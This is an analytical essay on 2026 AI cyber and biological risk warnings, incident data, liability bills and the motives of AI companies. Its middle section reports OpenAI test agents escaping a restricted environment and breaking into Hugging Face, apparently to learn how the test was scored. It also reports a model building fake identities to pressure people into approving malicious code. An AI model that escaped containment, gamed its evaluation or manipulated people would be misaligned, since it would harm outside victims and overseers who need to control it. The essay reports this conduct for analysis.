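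The last row refers to Google's count of 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI could easily explain the increase, but the count doesn't show how the attackers found the flaws, and a single month may be unusual.

### What do the incident counts show?

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, lists 5 incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. It classes 146 of the 289 as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was used and has evidence. Another 110 have strong evidence, such as code that looks as though a language model wrote it, and the other 33 are only suspected.

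The yearly totals make the trend look easier to measure than it is. They are counts of published reports, and companies and journalists were looking harder for AI involvement in 2026. The database also includes fraud with faked voices and video calls, which has little to do with the warnings about Mythos. Only 57 of the incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers.

The type of attack is more informative than the number of incidents. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, rather than just assisting a person, in 13 of the 80 incidents in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). More reporting would raise the total but not necessarily that share. It could still introduce some bias, because an attack by an autonomous agent is more newsworthy than a phishing email polished by a chatbot.

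### Does the Hugging Face break-in count?

OpenAI's models, not criminals, carried out the most famous AI intrusion of the year. In July, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity task, with their safeguards lowered. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's systems, moved through its servers until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and might have held the answers to the test.

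Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and suspected an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 House members wrote that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. They also cited a press report that the agents had been loose on the internet for more than four days and had targeted a second AI company.

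The letter refers to a single agent, but METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

This large intrusion happened within the period Anthropic had warned about. But Axios, which had described Mythos as "a hacker's dream weapon", was warning about people using such models to attack others, and nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Vetting customers would not have stopped the agents, and neither would refusals, which OpenAI had deliberately weakened for the test.

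The break-in is therefore poor evidence that misuse had become more common, but it shows that the agents could get out of a restricted environment and into a real company without human help. An attacker with a similar model and no safeguards might be able to do the same on purpose.

On the day of Altman's interview, OpenAI separately released policy proposals that raised the possibility of losing control of its models. They discussed dangerous AI systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. That description is closer to July's events than Altman's remarks on cyberattacks were, although there is no sign that the agents at Hugging Face were impossible to stop.

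Other models also misbehaved in tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its internet access wrongly. It also reports that UK AISI found Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project. The 2026 Mythos incident was worrying, but it happened during testing and did not involve criminals using the model.

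### Is there any known biological case?

No known biological attack in 2026 involved AI. The closest thing to a public record of misuse is five cases in Anthropic's September report, in which scientists used Claude for worrying research on viruses or toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Several projects had links to state programmes. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in the countries where the users were based, so the users or their suppliers hid their locations.

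The help they got varied widely. A researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters blocked the sensitive requests on its stronger models. That left the researcher with two of its weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and planning. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. That project aimed to weaken a virus, and the filters did not block it.

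The filters also allowed most of the work on toxins. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to identify what an expert meant to do with new research. Anthropic banned the accounts in all these cases, but one operator was back within days.

Altman had talked about terrorist groups, but none of the five cases involves one. The cases are evidence that skilled people in sensitive fields want these models and will evade restrictions to use them. Anthropic says they don't show that a biological threat from Claude is imminent. A secret weapons programme would look much like ordinary research from the outside, so the lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

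### How much does one quiet year prove?

No catastrophe followed the warning about major cyberattacks, but it is too early to conclude that the warning was wrong.

Suppose AI raised the chance of a major attack from 10% a year to 30%. Most people would call that "much more likely", but there would still be a 70% chance of a year without a major attack, compared with 90% if the risk hadn't risen. One quiet year is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Someone who began the year thinking the two figures equally plausible should end it giving the lower one a probability of 56%.

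A major attack would be stronger evidence, because it is three times as likely if the true figure is 30%. It would raise the same person's confidence in that figure from 50% to 75%. It would then take five quiet years in a row to outweigh the attack.

Anthropic said attacks had become "much more likely" but never published numbers, so the phrase could mean that the yearly risk rose from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 90%. In the first case, a year without an attack is almost worthless as a test of the warning, since the chance of such a year would only have fallen from 99% to 97%. In the second, it would count heavily against the warning, because such a year would be nine times as likely if the risk had stayed at 10%.

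A warning can also look wrong if officials and software companies heed it and prevent the attack by fixing the right flaws.

### How far did each prediction come true?

If "large-scale" refers to the number of victims, Anthropic's prediction has been fairly accurate. The Italian campaign and the theft from 200 customers of one software company are examples. The British and Swiss agencies also thought the threat had changed. Neither example is enough to prove the point, because ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts. Stronger evidence is how much of the work AI was doing by the autumn and how many different groups were using it.

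If "large-scale" refers to damage, the prediction has not come true so far. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is one reasonable standard for "world-shaking", and none of the attacks described above came close to it. As the calculation shows, that is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

Altman's milder forecast of "significant threats" from hacking came true within eight months, though it was also the safest of the predictions. His comment on biology is unresolved and may remain so because he set no date. The forecast by Britain's NCSC has held up well. The Swiss agency reports that attackers often use agents to search for known, unpatched flaws, much as the British agency expected.

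Testing Anthropic's warning properly would require a count of large attacks that used the same definition before and after April 2026 and recorded how much of each attack AI carried out. The public record falls far short of this. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and others may not have reported attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases, so readers often can't tell whether the attackers had a model as capable as those in the warnings. In August, House members were still asking OpenAI for the logs of the Hugging Face break-in.

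The record of AI's role in attacks may also become less reliable. Much of the firmest evidence comes from AI companies that saw attackers use their services. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company has logs to check, and investigators have to infer AI's role from what the attackers leave behind.

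## Were the warnings sincere, self-serving or both?

The warnings were probably both sincere and self-serving. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have believed much of what they told officials, and they also stood to gain from saying it. Much of the argument over their motives assumes that the warnings can't have been both.

### The case for good faith

OpenAI published its rules for rating dangerous models a year before the spring warnings, and in December 2025 it forecast that coming models might reach High in cybersecurity. Both companies warned officials before release, when there was still time to prepare, and let government testers examine the models. Bluffing would therefore have been risky, because UK AISI could have reported that Mythos was nothing special. Anthropic wrote that briefing the government was a "priority from the start", according to Nolan. It also gave up public sales of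 Mythos Preview.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends AI companies' warnings more generally. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also points out that experts with no stake in the companies are worried, citing Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

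The companies didn't invent the fear of AI. But the survey was about extinction, not whether the models of spring 2026 would make cyberattacks more likely. Someone who has sincerely worried about AI for 20 years can still exaggerate what a particular product can do.

Alexander also thinks such a plot would be self-defeating. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market over the kind of hacking abilities the company had warned about, which supports his view. If the warnings were marketing, they backfired badly, though Anthropic may not have expected this.

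### The case that the warnings served the companies

Telling people that a model is dangerously good at hacking also tells them it is good at programming. Serazio (2026) makes this argument about warnings of extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies it to system cards, which companies publish voluntarily, and suggests that the frightening stories in them are "the best advertising money can't buy". For example, OpenAI told one such story in the GPT-4 system card without mentioning that people had prompted the model and intervened.

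Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $900 billion valuation, overtaking OpenAI for the first time, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode expects claims of doom to get louder as AI companies try to justify such valuations. Anthropic raised the money about seven weeks after it announced Mythos. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show how much Mythos added to the valuation.

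A company that warns early can also influence the rules that follow. In *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, Allen and VandeHei (2026) wrote that Sam Altman had "every reason to hype the technology" to raise money. They called the policy proposals he released with his April interview "a play to shape regulation before regulation shapes them". In their view, OpenAI wanted to be seen as the responsible company that warned people and offered solutions, a role Anthropic had taken first.

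Altman's later remarks show how hard it can be to tell a warning from a sales pitch. In September, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, he said the company had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

Other critics think the companies mainly want to distract people. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). This objection applies better to talk of extinction than to the warnings about hacking, because criminals were already using AI to break into companies and UK AISI had independently confirmed some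 of Mythos's abilities.

### Does the motive matter?

Proof that Anthropic was sincere, or that it wanted publicity, would not show whether Mythos was dangerous. Similarly, someone who sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate crime, but crime figures are a better guide to the risk of burglary than the seller's character.

A company's motive affects how much its warning should count as evidence. Suppose a company would warn officials 90% of the time if its model were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of danger at 75% after hearing the warning. But if the company profits from warnings and would give one 90% of the time in either case, the same person should stay at 50%. The warning would then be no evidence of either danger or safety, so people would need other evidence.

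Some of the evidence about hacking came from outside OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI ran its own tests, and companies such as Mozilla and Cloudflare tried Mythos on their own code. Altman did not cite a test when he warned about terrorists and novel pathogens, so outsiders had less evidence for judging that warning, and his credibility matters more.

Looking for actions that a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to take can help tell the two accounts apart. Such a company would avoid very expensive steps, and it would have little reason to repeat its warnings in private, where customers and investors can't hear them. It might welcome vague or distant regulation, but it would resist rules that could stop it from selling a model.

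### What did the companies say in private?

This test is the hardest of the three to apply because little is known about the private briefings. What Anthropic reportedly told officials in March is broadly consistent with its public announcement in April, but outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI.

Better evidence came in October, when Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were "privately gaming out scenarios" for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe (recounted in Herbst, *The Clause That Can't Fire*, 2026). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. People who thought their own warnings were hype would have little reason to prepare for them to come true. But the executives reportedly also wanted to influence the rules that politicians would turn to after such a catastrophe,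 as critics suspect. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Most of what is known about the private talks comes from Axios, which has commercial ties to OpenAI. OpenAI helps fund some of Axios's local newsrooms, provides it with AI tools and can use part of its archive, under an agreement that Axios discloses.

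The agreement doesn't easily explain the March column, which drew attention to a rival's model. Allen and VandeHei were also blunt about Altman's motives in the column that reported his warnings. A more general concern is that a news outlet that depends on access to executives and officials has a reason to make their statements sound very important.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

On April 6, the day Axios published Altman's warnings, OpenAI released *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page document on how to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Its proposals included a public fund to give every American a stake in the growth from AI, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a four-day working week. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also lists audits for "a narrow set of highly capable models" that threaten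 national security.

OpenAI called its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) a starting point. The company's own commitments in it were modest. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and promised to host discussions in Washington.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, noted that reforms on this scale would need enormous political effort. Read that way, he wrote, the document was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On this view, OpenAI could look constructive by discussing a distant new social contract while avoiding rules that would bind it now. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Leicht wanted the industry to put its lobbying skills and political money behind the agenda instead.

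Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the document "a real improvement" and liked its ideas on audits and incident reporting. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund was campaigning against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

OpenAI had also opposed similar measures before. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits and incident reports. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making such rules, but that explanation is harder to accept because OpenAI was asking states to make them by May 2026.

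The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, objected that the blueprint welcomed "vast new government powers" and would entangle business with government, whereas other critics thought it asked for too little. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, but didn't see that as a reason to dismiss the blueprint.

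### Who should pay for a catastrophe?

OpenAI's position on liability that month was much harder to reconcile with Altman's warnings. It backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI companies from liability for catastrophes, including cases where AI helped someone create or use a biological weapon. The table compares it with the bill that both companies later supported, using details from Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

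| | SB 3444 | SB 315 (first introduced as SB 3261) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | No liability for catastrophes, unless the company caused them intentionally or recklessly | The largest companies must write a safety framework, follow it and pay for outside audits |
| What counted as a catastrophe | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 50 people killed or seriously injured, in the earlier version |
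| OpenAI | Supported it in April, then rejected the liability shield in May | Endorsed it in May |
| Anthropic | Opposed it | Supported the earlier version in April and endorsed SB 315 in May |

To qualify for protection under SB 3444, a company also had to publish a safety plan, but the bill included no way to enforce the plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter in the law on highly dangerous activities, and that this bill set the bar "very low".

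In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. She said the company had been "silent" on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. Her explanation is not very convincing, because OpenAI had testified for the bill, the shield was its most prominent feature, and the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the company changed its position, and the bill it then endorsed was much stronger.

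Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028.

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the endorsement as part of a plan by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, to get large states to pass matching laws that the industry could accept. Lehane modelled the plan on the industry's campaign for state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates regarded as giveaways to the industry. But Calvin, who accuses OpenAI of weakening earlier safety laws in California and New York, had expected the company to oppose the Illinois audits and was pleasantly surprised that it didn't.

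### Should the government be able to stop a release?

Altman went to Washington in early June to argue against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day before he met with members of Congress, proposed mandatory CAISI tests of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but was "not to approve or block deployments", and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and it now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

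These proposals would have bound OpenAI more than anything in the April document, though perhaps not soon, because the tests would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan's most important requirements depended on steps OpenAI had not spelled out.

Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new releases, so Altman had an obvious financial reason to oppose approvals. A sincere company could also reasonably fear giving officials a general power to block releases. Nine days after Altman's visit, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without explaining why, which shows how officials might use such a power. But under OpenAI's plan, the company would still make the final decision on releasing a model that it considered dangerous.

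On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane wanted shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop, and he endorsed four California bills, including one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, but Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

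Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the announcement followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue. After the Hugging Face break-in, some regulation probably looked unavoidable. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

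Lehane proposed rules that would cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. This doesn't fit well with the common suspicion that large AI companies want rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. But he still pointed to the June plan as the way forward and did not withdraw OpenAI's opposition to government approvals.

A month later, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" because of its benefits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Accepting some harm from AI is consistent with believing the warnings.

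OpenAI sacrificed the most when it responded to Astra by pausing some of its research and delaying a major training run. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do that. The response is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously by August, but weaker evidence of what it believed in April.

### How does Anthropic's record compare?

Anthropic's main sacrifice in the spring was to keep Mythos Preview off the public market. The size of that sacrifice is hard to estimate, because partners were due to pay for the model once their credits ran out, the decision brought enormous publicity, and a closely related model went on general sale two months later. Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause training in February, and in August it carried on while OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's record of making sacrifices is at least as good as Anthropic's.

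Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on binding rules. Its state policy chief, Cesar Fernandez, called the Illinois liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the company supported the stronger bill a month before OpenAI did. Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, including Anthropic's own. This is the hardest part of its record to explain as marketing, since officials could use that power against its products. A cynic could answer that Anthropic sells itself as the safe AI company, so even positions that could hurt its business help its brand.

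Anthropic has also sometimes put its principles ahead of sales. It risked government business by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* praises that refusal, even though the article is wary of self-interest in anything large technology companies propose. But the dispute with the Pentagon had nothing to do with the warnings about Mythos.

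Dario Amodei's own denials are much weaker evidence, because he would presumably have made them whether or not they were true. In a July 2025 podcast, he angrily rejected what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said about Anthropic's motives, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The objection that doesn't depend on motive

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was more concerned with who had made the decision about Mythos than with whether it was right. He told Nolan that the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Anthropic chose who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools ever built, much as OpenAI decides what counts as Critical. Even if the executives are sincere, they may be wrong, and the public can't vote them out.

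OpenAI largely agrees with the diagnosis. Lehane wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and he wanted democratically accountable standards to replace those rules. But OpenAI's June plan let the company that built a model decide whether to release it.

Under the Illinois law, auditors will check from 2028 whether each large developer follows its safety framework, and the audit reports must be published, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the developers still write those frameworks themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with rules that were too weak.
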